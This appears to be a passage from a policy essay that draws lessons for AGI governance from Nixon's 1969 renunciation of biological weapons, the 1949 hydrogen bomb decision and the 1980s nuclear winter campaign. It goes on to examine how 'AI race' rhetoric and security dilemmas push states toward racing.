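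Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard and sent him papers on biological weapons. In an email to the historian Niall Ferguson, Meselson (2010) gave Kissinger a good part of the credit for the outcome, because Kissinger had made every department argue for and against each option and had then recommended renunciation himself. The president's science advisers also wanted to destroy the stocks.

By the time the National Security Council met on 18 November, every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, admitted that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. The Secretary of State said there was "not really much disagreement", according to the minutes reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014).

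The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) recorded the result a week later. The United States would renounce all biological warfare, limit its research to defense, dispose of its stocks and support the aims of the British draft treaty. It would keep chemical weapons to deter or answer a chemical attack, and the ban on using them first would not cover tear gas or herbicides. The memorandum doesn't explain these decisions, so the reasons have to come from the earlier papers.

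### What officials meant by uncontrollable

In October, the staff of the National Security Council had called biological agents "relatively uncontrollable" while explaining why the weapons had no clear military use. They meant that nobody could be confident of confining the effects, even to a large target area. A commander needs to know where a weapon's effects will stop, so an uncontrollable weapon is a poor one even if it endangers nobody outside the war. In his public statement, Nixon used the word more broadly, to cover epidemics across the world.

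Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, came closest to that broader meaning at the November meeting. "We don't know how it spreads," he said, and he was unsure about epidemics. But some officials disputed that the weapons were uncontrollable even in the narrower sense. The interagency report listed uncertain control as its first argument against keeping lethal biological weapons, but a footnote cited tests as evidence that control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack.

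Officials had other reasons to think the weapons were useless. DuBridge pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to appear, and that retaliating with biological weapons might take another two. The council's staff thought that in an all-out war, germs would add little to the damage from nuclear weapons. Wheeler answered that the program was a cheap deterrent, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. He also warned that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days but would need two or three years to reopen if it closed.

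Nuclear weapons were probably the most important reason for Nixon's decision, because they disposed of Wheeler's argument, the only strong one for keeping biological weapons. Laird told the meeting that biological weapons had no deterrent quality. In August, Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, had written to Kissinger that a group of scientists and arms control experts thought biological weapons added nothing to nuclear deterrence. Nixon apparently agreed. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anybody used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

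Meselson preferred a different argument, which he later called irrefutable. In 1963 an officer at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research center in Maryland, told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon. He concluded, as he explained in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, that the United States should want strategic weapons to stay too expensive for poor countries. This argument is missing from the interagency report's list of reasons against lethal biological weapons and from the arguments in Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon, though it may have influenced people in conversation. It also fits poorly with the official case, because a weapon that doesn't work would be of little use to a poor country too.

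Protest explains the timing of Nixon's decision better than its substance. At the November meeting, Laird complained that opponents of biological weapons also opposed chemical ones, which he thought necessary for deterrence. Giving up biological weapons made nerve gas easier to defend, and the decision memorandum abolished the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". The protesters objected mainly to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which continued. Nixon also wanted the credit. According to Wampler, the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it.

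### Whether uncontrollability moved the decision

If loss of control had been the main reason, Nixon should have given up the weapons that could spread and kept the ones that could not. His choices followed military usefulness more closely:

| Weapon | Could it spread by infection? | Military value, as officials saw it | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Some kinds could | Doubtful to all but the Joint Chiefs | Gave up |
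| Toxins | No | Slight | Gave up |
| Lethal chemical weapons | No | Needed for deterrence | Kept for retaliation |
| Tear gas and herbicides | No | In daily use in Vietnam | Kept using |

The most revealing case is toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum. They do not multiply or pass from one person to another. The November decision had not settled whether they were chemical or biological. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) recommended treating them as biological weapons, since the country would lose nothing important by doing so. In February 1970 Nixon renounced them, whether made by organisms or by chemists. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the paper's section on presidential credibility had mattered to the president. That section quoted a newspaper editorial that asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism.

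Nixon's public statement also fit possible future biological weapons better than those in the American arsenal. Most of the germs in that arsenal, including anthrax, tularemia and Q fever, rarely or never pass from person to person. If used in an attack, they could drift or contaminate land but were unlikely to start a global epidemic.

It's possible, though, that a thriller frightened Nixon more than the staff papers did. Meselson gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space, and Kissinger passed it to Nixon. Meselson says Kissinger told him that it made a big impression on the president. But Meselson was recalling this secondhand more than fifty years later, and neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs.

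Most likely, doubts about whether biological weapons could be controlled helped officials see them as useless, and Nixon then used a broader version of the argument, that the weapons endangered everybody, to justify a decision he had other reasons to make. The public argument still had value because other governments could adopt it. If he had said that the United States could manage without biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons, countries without nuclear weapons would have had a reason to keep their biological ones.

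It may also have helped that the argument reached Nixon quietly. Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement and asked whether his paper had been useful. According to the record of the call, which is in the same papers as Slater's letter, Kissinger said that it had, and that doing things quietly had made it hard to mobilize objections.

### How Moscow read the renunciation

Kissinger had told Nixon that the British draft treaty provided for no on-site inspections and relied on United Nations investigations. Nobody in the government wanted to accept it unchanged. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, had no inspections either. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Washington could accept this because it had already given up the weapons and did not think a cheat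 would gain much.

The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then greatly expanded its own program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which did secret weapons work behind a civilian front, and by the late 1980s the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth about the program only in 1992.

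Many people who worked on these weapons seem to have thought the Americans were doing the same. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, said he believed it until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons program. Wampler lists several things that added to this suspicion. In 1964 a retired American general, J. H. Rothschild, had said that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The 1969 decision allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defense required it, and some of that work stayed secret. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stockpile, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order.

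The CIA's stockpile cannot explain why the expansion began, because the expansion was already under way when the committee reported. A more direct cause may have been American disinformation. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that US agencies had fed Moscow false information suggesting that the American program continued in secret. If he was right, those agencies were undermining Nixon's public renunciation.

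Soviet leaders may also have believed Nixon and seen a chance to overtake a rival that had stopped. In the early 1970s, Soviet biologists were telling them that the country had fallen behind in molecular biology and that the new science could produce better weapons. The available evidence doesn't show which belief mattered more to the leaders who approved the expansion, and Alibek's beliefs are weak evidence of what the Politburo believed in 1972. Either way, hearing that the weapons were uncontrollable did not persuade them to stop.

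The renunciation was also a weak costly signal, meaning an act that an insincere sender would be unwilling to take. According to Wheeler, the stockpiles amounted to pounds, not tons. Most American officials thought they were giving up something useless, and Soviet analysts could easily have worked that out. Nixon could renounce the weapons easily because they seemed to be worth so little, but this also made his renunciation less convincing. Inspections might have made up for that, but the Convention didn't include any.

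### The hydrogen bomb in 1949

Twenty years earlier, a similar warning had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy collapsed. In October the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program.

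Six of them wrote that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that the country should never produce it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi argued separately that the bomb's very existence would be "a danger to humanity as a whole" because its destructiveness had no limit. They suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

Lee DuBridge, one of the six, told Truman that the hydrogen bomb was too destructive to build and later told Nixon that biological weapons were too unpredictable to keep. Only Nixon took his advice. The scientists' standing is unlikely to explain the difference, since Oppenheimer's committee included some of the most respected physicists in the country. However, the committee's advice was secret and had no public campaign behind it.

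The committee's majority had anticipated the main objection. It argued that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective a reply as a hydrogen bomb. This was close to the argument that worked in 1969, but most of Truman's advisers did not accept it. The Joint Chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By one account, he asked only whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice.

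The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead either way. That suggests Truman's fear was reasonable, but it doesn't show that restraint would have harmed the United States much. The Americans could have tested a hydrogen bomb some time after the Soviets did and still had far more atomic bombs.

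The two warnings also differed in what they implied about the owner's power. A hydrogen bomb's destructive power might be limitless, but its owner could choose where to drop it, so military planners could hear the scientists' description as a recommendation. Nobody wanted to own a biological weapon that might be useless when needed and then drift onto their own troops.

### Checking the conditions against AGI

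The closest parallel between AGI and biological weapons is the problem of control. An official who believes that nobody could control a superintelligence has the kind of reason for restraint that Nixon's advisers had, because its builder could not aim it. But if the official thinks a careful developer could keep control, and hears only that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, the warning is more like the one in 1949.

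In 1969 even the people in charge of US biological weapons doubted that the weapons were useful, but almost nobody says that about AGI. Military planners, intelligence agencies and companies all expect to benefit from better AI well before it becomes uncontrollable, if it ever does. Each useful AI system also makes it harder to believe that the next one will be useless to its owner.

Nixon also had nuclear weapons as a substitute for biological ones. Nuclear weapons can deter a rival from attacking with AGI, but they cannot replace AGI in designing new medicines or speeding up economic growth. Superintelligence might also weaken nuclear deterrence. A president's threat to "nuke" a country for overtaking America in AI would not be very credible.

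The United States could also tolerate cheating. The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale, and the balance of power hardly changed. A government that gave up AGI while its rival secretly continued might fall permanently behind. If the warning about control is right, that government would also suffer the catastrophe its rival caused. An agreement on AGI would therefore need much better verification than the Biological Weapons Convention had, whichever framing persuaded governments to sign it.

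Nixon expected his decision to be popular at home, and limits on AGI might be popular too, since recent polls suggest that many Americans put safety ahead of the lead over China. But Nixon's decision hurt only a small program and a few reluctant generals, while limits on AGI would hurt some of the country's largest companies, which are in a good position to fight back and would probably do so while the government was still deciding.

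The comparison with AGI is weakest on civilian benefits. *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (Byron, 2012) notes that when Nixon sent the Convention to the Senate in August 1972, he said it would help devote biology to "the service of mankind". He could promise this because doctors kept their vaccines and laboratories kept their bacteria after germ weapons were given up. With AGI, the system that might find a cure for cancer could be the same one that escapes its makers' control, so a ban would give up the benefit together with the danger.

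Governments might give up less by banning only superintelligence and keeping more limited AI, if they could agree on where one ends and the other begins. Laird drew a similar line when he insisted on distinguishing biological from chemical weapons, and the government changed its vocabulary to match. Trump's order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" put both kinds under one name, so an American official who wanted to give up only superintelligence would now first have to find another name for it.

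## Nuclear winter and the message that a war has no winner

Nixon gave up weapons that most of his officials thought useless. In 1983 five American scientists made a similar argument about the nuclear weapons that both superpowers valued most. They calculated that the smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet, including the country that started and won the war. Their warning is the closest precedent for telling governments that nobody can win a race to AGI.

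### Soot, sunlight and the threshold

The idea of nuclear winter came from studying a dust storm on Mars. The storm covered the planet when the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in 1971. The dust absorbed sunlight and warmed the air, while the ground below became much colder than usual. Carl Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon later used the same physics to calculate how much volcanic dust cools the Earth, and their results agreed well with measurements. They then worked with Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman to study how nuclear war would affect the climate. *Science* published their paper, *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), which became known as TTAPS after their initials.

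Nuclear bombs throw up dust when they explode on the ground and start fires when they explode above cities. The smoke matters most because its black soot absorbs a lot of sunlight. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but very intense fires can lift some of it into the stratosphere, where it lasts much longer.

The main TTAPS case was a war of 5,000 megatons and 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry. In wars of about that size, smoke and dust circled the Earth within two weeks. Daylight fell to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25 °C.

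The more surprising result was that the cold and dark would be almost as severe after a much smaller war, in which 1,000 warheads totalling 100 megatons burned the centers of 100 cities. Sagan suggested a threshold for catastrophe of very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. At the time, the superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads.

That threshold was less secure than the main result. The calculation for the small war used a figure of 3.3 per cent for the share of material burned in city centers that would rise as smoke, compared with 1.1 per cent in the main case. At 1.1 per cent, the small war would have produced a third as much smoke, probably well below the 100 million tons that Sagan thought would trigger severe effects. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) raised another problem, noting that the climate responds to the mass of smoke and that the effects would worsen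 gradually instead of starting at a particular number of warheads.

### A first strike that ruins the attacker

Strategists in 1983 worried about a disarming first strike, in which one side destroys the other's missiles before they can be launched. Sagan estimated that a convincing strike on land targets would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, probably enough to cross the threshold for nuclear winter. The attacker would then freeze its own farmland even if the victim never fired back, an outcome Sagan called "a pyrrhic victory of ten days' duration".

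Ordinary deterrence depends on the attacker expecting retaliation. If Sagan was right about nuclear winter, a large first strike was a mistake even if the other side did not retaliate. The claim that nobody could control a superintelligence similarly implies that building one would be a mistake whatever rival governments did.

Nuclear winter was a reason not to use a large arsenal, but a government could fully accept the warning and still keep its weapons for deterrence. To argue for disarmament, Sagan therefore had to add that an accident or a mad leader could cause the catastrophe as long as arsenals stayed above the threshold for nuclear winter. With AGI, building the system may itself be dangerous, so a government that believed the warning would find it harder to carry on as before.

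Sagan wanted both sides to cut their arsenals by more than 90 per cent, which he thought would leave enough for deterrence. He opposed missile defense because even optimists expected 5 to 30 per cent of attacking missiles to get through, and in a full exchange that could be enough to cause a nuclear winter.

Sagan also saw that governments might draw other conclusions. They could develop small, accurate warheads that burrowed underground and started few fires, which he called "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon". A country with a few nuclear weapons might build up to the threshold to be taken seriously as a great power. He thought governments would probably reject that idea as too dangerous, but it shows that a weak state can use a warning about how little it takes to cause a catastrophe to work out what it needs to threaten one.

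### The campaign

Nearly 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. The public announcement came at a conference in Washington on 31 October, more than seven weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), published in the magazine *Reason*, drew attention to this order of events and quoted a man who had worked on the story and thought the campaign's timing was lucky. He said reporters returning from the American invasion of Grenada "quickly ran out of news" and needed something else to write about.

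Sagan addressed the public and officials separately. To reach the public, he wrote an article for the popular magazine *Parade*, worked with a public relations firm and prepared presentations for a tour of college campuses. He also joined a televised discussion after ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war. Knoblauch (2014), a historian who reviewed research on the campaign, estimates that Sagan reached tens of millions of Americans that night.

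Sagan addressed officials in an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He thanked Robert McNamara, a former defense secretary, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, for discussing the article or reviewing a draft.

He also knew that the warning had to reach Moscow. "A Doomsday Machine is useless if the potential adversary is ignorant of its presence," he wrote. Soviet scientists published their own climate calculations, and one of them, Vladimir Aleksandrov, testified before Congress. The physicist Sergei Kapitsa appeared on American television from Moscow. According to *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013), Kapitsa connected nuclear winter with Byron's poem "Darkness", written after a volcanic eruption had spoiled the summer of 1816.

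In the *Parade* article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), Sagan cautioned that the group might have left out something important and that the effects might be more modest. But he told the same readers that scientists were still arguing only about "points of detail". In *Foreign Affairs* he wrote that there appeared to be no significant disagreement about the conclusions, although plenty emerged within about a year.

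### How Washington used the warning

Accounts of Congress's response differ. Knoblauch writes that Congress largely ignored nuclear winter and names one supportive senator, William Proxmire of Wisconsin. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) say in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* that policymakers took the findings seriously, pointing out that Congress held several hearings and ordered the Pentagon to report on the subject. Congress seems to have been willing to ask about nuclear winter but not to cut weapons because of it.

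Sagan had expected some officials to deny the danger, but in its 1985 report the Pentagon accepted that it might be real and concluded that existing policy was right. It argued that the possible effects on the climate strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the way to prevent it was to keep deterrence strong. It rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter would restrain the Soviet Union without deterrence, because Americans could never be certain what Soviet leaders believed or how they would behave in a crisis.

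The historian Lawrence Badash argues that the Reagan administration went further and used nuclear winter to support missile defense. In March 1983 Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a program to shoot down incoming missiles. If a few hundred explosions could ruin the climate, stopping each missile might seem more valuable. Sagan had already explained why he thought this was wrong, but his warning made the argument easy to make.

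The danger that nuclear winter posed to everyone could also be used as an argument against more countries acquiring nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Implications of the Nuclear Winter Thesis* introduces a government-released report on strategy by saying that the new evidence reinforced the need to stop more countries from starting weapons programs.

Officials heard about nuclear winter from the government's own scientists as well as from Carl Sagan, a famous campaigner. A 1983 study at the government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that a full-scale war could cool continental areas by up to 30 °C and cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more (Portside, 2024). In February 1984 a Pentagon agency used the phrase "atmospheric trauma" in a briefing, and Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible" (National Security Archive, 2022). American strategy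 stayed much the same despite this evidence, so more confirmation of Sagan's figures would probably not have changed it.

The government paid for more research. In March 1986 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed this work in *Nuclear Winter* and called nuclear winter a plausible theory with many uncertainties. It found that researchers still knew little about how much smoke a nuclear war would produce, the most important number in the calculation.

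### How Moscow used the warning

Soviet officials promoted nuclear winter abroad as a certainty. In October 1985 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *A Soviet view of nuclear winter*, which claimed that research pointed to a unanimous conclusion and that the worst case should guide policy. The American intelligence assessment of December 1984 described a coordinated campaign to persuade Western publics that the American arsenal was too large and that the United States was mainly to blame for the arms race. It also reported that Soviet scientists privately admitted that substantial uncertainties remained.

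Sagan had thanked Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations", but according to the assessment, their calculations relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and models. Aleksandrov had obtained versions of a climate model on visits to the United States. His computer in Moscow took about 40 hours to simulate one year with a simplified version, while an American Cray would have taken about eight minutes. His group also tended to get more severe results than Western researchers did. According to a report issued through the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, most Soviet publications ignored later, milder estimates for political reasons, including some by Soviet scientists.

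American intelligence had its own reasons to see propaganda in anything Moscow said, but the analysts admitted in the assessment that they did not know what senior Soviet leaders privately thought about nuclear winter. They believed that these leaders, including Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, had been briefed on it. They expected no change in Soviet nuclear forces, because the evidence was not yet convincing and, "more important", because Soviet leaders could see no response to nuclear winter in American weapons programs.

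The Pentagon reasoned similarly. In its report, it complained that the Soviets merely repeated American analysis and exploited it for propaganda. Each government could therefore treat the other's behavior as a sign that its rival had not taken the warning seriously. In a stag hunt, that suspicion is enough to stop two governments from restraining themselves, even if both believe the danger is real.

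The danger might not have been shared equally either. The intelligence analysts noted that winds could carry smoke from America and Europe to the Soviet Union faster than smoke from Soviet cities would reach the United States. They also thought that a Soviet government convinced of nuclear winter might move towards smaller and more accurate warheads, conventional forces or even biological weapons instead of disarming. They suggested that a large increase in food stockpiles would be an early sign of real concern, because the country would have to plan for about a year of basic survival.

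Talking about nuclear winter could be dangerous inside the Soviet Union. Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group, an unofficial peace group, held demonstrations to publicize it as a threat unrelated to ideology. The authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". He was still in prison when International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, an organization with American and Soviet members, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

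The historian Paul Rubinson argues that the Soviet authorities' silence at home reinforced a belief that they cared nothing for their own people, and that nuclear winter became a symbol of free speech. Brodsky's treatment also gave Americans a good reason to distrust what Soviet officials told them about nuclear winter. If the Soviet government believed the warning and wanted Americans to believe it too, it would have done better to let its own citizens repeat it.

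### Whether nuclear winter helped to end the arms race

Badash concluded that nuclear winter was scientifically plausible but did little to shape policy. In *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, Rubinson (2014) argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss it, because it influenced the American debate about nuclear weapons and resonated in the Soviet Union. The two historians disagree less than they seem to, since an argument can influence a debate without changing government policy.

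Rubinson's bolder claim concerns Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. Knoblauch reports Rubinson's conclusion that Gorbachev was among the leaders who listened, and suggests that nuclear winter may have given him another reason to reduce military commitments. Gorbachev later cited nuclear winter, but a leader's explanation of his motives after the fact is weak evidence, particularly when it makes him look wise. He also had several other reasons to want cuts.

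If the warning did influence Gorbachev, it probably reached him through the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who had organized the Soviet research on nuclear winter. The American analysts of 1984 saw Velikhov as the main promoter of a propaganda effort. In December 1984, the month they finished their assessment, he was invited to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain, and he became one of Gorbachev's close advisers. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who worked with him on arms control, remembers him as a man who wanted to end the arms race, and he could have wanted that while also promoting propaganda.

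Von Hippel, however, credits Velikhov's circle mostly with practical advice on other subjects. In 1984 two of Velikhov's colleagues led a study that advised against copying Star Wars, because countermeasures would be cheaper and more effective. Gorbachev called missile defense "sheer fantasy" the next year and phased out most of the equivalent Soviet programs. In the summer of 1985 he also stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same.

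The Reagan administration said nobody could verify a test ban, so Velikhov arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in July 1986. Many Politburo members disliked the idea. Velikhov said that when Gorbachev asked whether it should go ahead, he replied that the Americans had already arrived.

Moscow had risked nothing by giving speeches about nuclear winter, but these instruments could have exposed cheating. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union reciprocated, though persuading the Senate took another six years. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), three of the scientists involved write that demonstrations and site visits can attract much more government attention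 than papers do. Some skepticism is reasonable because they are describing their own achievements, but the House vote supports their claim.

The treaties that followed also show little sign of influence from Sagan's theory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated 2,611 missiles, and the strategic arms treaty of 1991 cut deployed strategic warheads by about half. Half of the 18,000 that Sagan had counted would still be 9,000, more than four times the top of his range for the nuclear winter threshold. Negotiators trying to prevent a nuclear winter would presumably have set lower limits.

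The timing doesn't fit well either, since nobody learned anything decisive about the climate in 1987, the year the negotiations got moving. Star Wars had held them up until then because Moscow would accept deep cuts only if Washington limited missile defense. By 1987 a skeptical Congress had restricted the program to research, and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov was arguing that it would fail on its own. In February, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop linking cuts to missile defense, and he agreed.

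The Soviet economy was in trouble, and the missiles NATO had deployed under a 1979 decision gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Public pressure was already strong in June 1982, when about a million people demonstrated in New York, more than a year before Sagan's announcement of nuclear winter. The warning was probably a minor cause of the arms cuts, useful mainly to people who already wanted them. It may have done more good by giving American and Soviet scientists another subject to work on together.

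### The revised science

The first TTAPS calculations used a simplified atmosphere in which smoke moved up and down but did not spread sideways. Critics also argued that rain would remove more of the smoke, and that a war in winter would lower temperatures less than one in summer. Sagan knew about some of these problems. In *Foreign Affairs* he estimated that a more realistic circulation might reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30 per cent, but he left that correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out effects that might have made the cold last longer, so his omissions did not all favour his argument.

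The popular version sounded worse than the scientists' later summary of the same study. In the *Parade* version, land temperatures fell about 38 degrees, from a normal average of 13 °C to −25 °C, everywhere except in narrow strips along the coast. In 1990 Turco, Toon and colleagues wrote in *Climate and Smoke* that their original paper had projected an average land cooling of 10 to 25 degrees, with 30 to 35 degrees only in the interiors of continents. They described these as first-order estimates.

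Many other studies in the 1980s still predicted a large change in the climate, but others found a much smaller one. Some of the opposition was political. The physicist Edward Teller, a strong supporter of nuclear weapons, attacked Sagan's work, and the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the dispute as part of a wider campaign by anticommunist scientists against arms control. But Sagan had made himself an easy target by announcing a scientific result and a plan for disarmament at almost the same time. Knoblauch notes that even two of Sagan's biographers treated his campaign as an embarrassment.

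Research on nuclear winter almost stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists modelled a war between India and Pakistan. Most of the new studies found that even a war of that size would affect the global climate. A study at Los Alamos National Laboratory found almost no effect, and Robock, one of the scientists behind the revival, published a critical comment on it with two colleagues in 2019. Robock (2010), in *Nuclear winter*, concluded that a war between the United States and Russia could still produce a nuclear winter, and that more people might die of hunger in countries outside the war than from the bombs.

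Scouras and colleagues reviewed the field and found the science unresolved. They call nuclear winter potentially the most severe consequence of nuclear war, but researchers still disagree about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and nobody can test this directly. Some studies assume a quantity of smoke, which makes their results hard to compare with those of studies that try to calculate it.

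### What exaggeration cost

Scouras and colleagues put the end of the Cold War first among the reasons that governments lost interest in nuclear winter. They also mention impractical policy proposals, persistent uncertainty and the mixing of science with politics. Exaggeration was probably not the main reason, and a more careful campaign would still have run into most of these problems.

Overstating the theory's certainty did the most harm to Sagan's policy proposals. His call to cut nuclear arsenals by more than 90 per cent depended on the threshold for nuclear winter, one of the least certain parts of the theory. An official who doubted the threshold could dismiss the cuts without deciding whether a large war would damage the climate. Sagan's range for the threshold was also very wide, and in the climate games, groups often failed to cooperate when they did not know where the danger began.

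Much milder effects would have supported the claim that an attacker would ruin itself. Sagan wrote that a fall of 12 to 15 degrees would be enough to wipe out American wheat and corn, and a fall of one degree would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. The intelligence assessment of 1984 concluded that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, some areas could still lose significant crops. Sagan could have based his argument against a first strike on the milder estimates, and critics would have had less to attack. He might also have had a smaller audience, since a partial crop failure is less dramatic on television than a frozen planet.

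The warning to countries outside the conflict lasted better. Sagan had argued that India, Brazil or Nigeria could collapse even if no bombs fell on them, and he hoped that such countries would put pressure on the nuclear powers. The United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988) followed requests from the General Assembly in 1985 and 1986. Countries that are not trying to build AGI have a similar interest in what the leading countries do, though they may have just as little power over it.

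People who warn that AGI will certainly kill everybody take the same risk Sagan did. If one powerful system after another turns out to be controllable, officials may decide the whole warning was false. The warning does not depend on certainty, because in the payoff model even a fairly small chance of catastrophe could make racing alone a bad choice.

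## How talk of winning can push states to race

Sagan told the superpowers that nobody would win a nuclear war, but American officials now often hear that AI is a contest someone will win. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes a government that treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". This strategic-prize message can push a country towards racing even if many of its officials doubt that AGI is close. Much of its effect comes through domestic politics and the conclusions a rival country draws from hearing it.

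### Why safety rules start to look like a handicap

A bigger prize makes racing more attractive, as in the payoff model, and talk of a prize usually also raises the fear of losing. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest single risk of AI was China winning global dominance. A November 2025 executive order compared the urgency of the government's AI work to that of the Manhattan Project, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a Common Dreams opinion piece that attacks the policy.

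A safety rule that delays a product normally loses the company some sales, but officials who see AI as a race think it might also lose the country its lead. Transformer describes Mark Zuckerberg making this argument to the Senate in 2018, when he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website claimed that the bill would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and ignored how risky their uses were, so the campaign may not have caused the veto.

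The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine*, says American technology firms' main argument against regulation is that the United States would lose ground to China. He doubts that the argument works even on its own terms, because China has repeatedly copied or stolen American breakthroughs, and a lead that China can copy is not worth much risk.

The argument that regulation would let China win can be right. If a rival is three months behind, a rule that stops training for a year would probably give up the lead, but a two-week safety test would not. Lobbyists can say that China will win in either case, and legislators cannot tell from the slogan how long the delay would be.

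### Who gains from repeating it

Companies can also profit from describing AI as a prize to be won. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defense contractors were warning about China. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support requests ranging from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, thinks companies are also using the race to avoid safety scrutiny of military AI.

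The political scientist Jack Snyder explained in *Myths of Empire* (1991) why exaggerated claims about foreign threats can last. A few groups gain much from a competitive policy, while the burden is spread thinly across everyone else. The same groups often control the information that could prove them wrong. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in the AI industry's lobbying. AI companies probably know more than anyone else about how close AGI is, and officials have few independent ways to check.

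In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. Officials could check the claim about China, and it held up poorly. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that one official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

People who profit from a claim can also believe it. In January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the AI war. Two months later, he, Hendrycks and Schmidt published a paper warning that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage it. Wang would have had little reason to publish that warning if he cared only about sales.

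### The security dilemma

Rival states also hear talk of AGI as a prize to be won, and this can feed a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Suppose the United States starts a crash program because it fears that China will get AGI first. Chinese planners can see the program but not the fear behind it, so they start their own. The United States then takes the Chinese program as proof that its fear was justified, and both countries end up racing even though neither wanted to dominate the other.

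In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defense. AGI may well meet both conditions. Some analysts expect advanced AI to favor attackers, for instance in designing biological weapons. In Perry World House's collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI often work identically. Without access to many secrets, an outsider could not tell whether a data center was being used to find new drugs or to find ways into a rival's command system.

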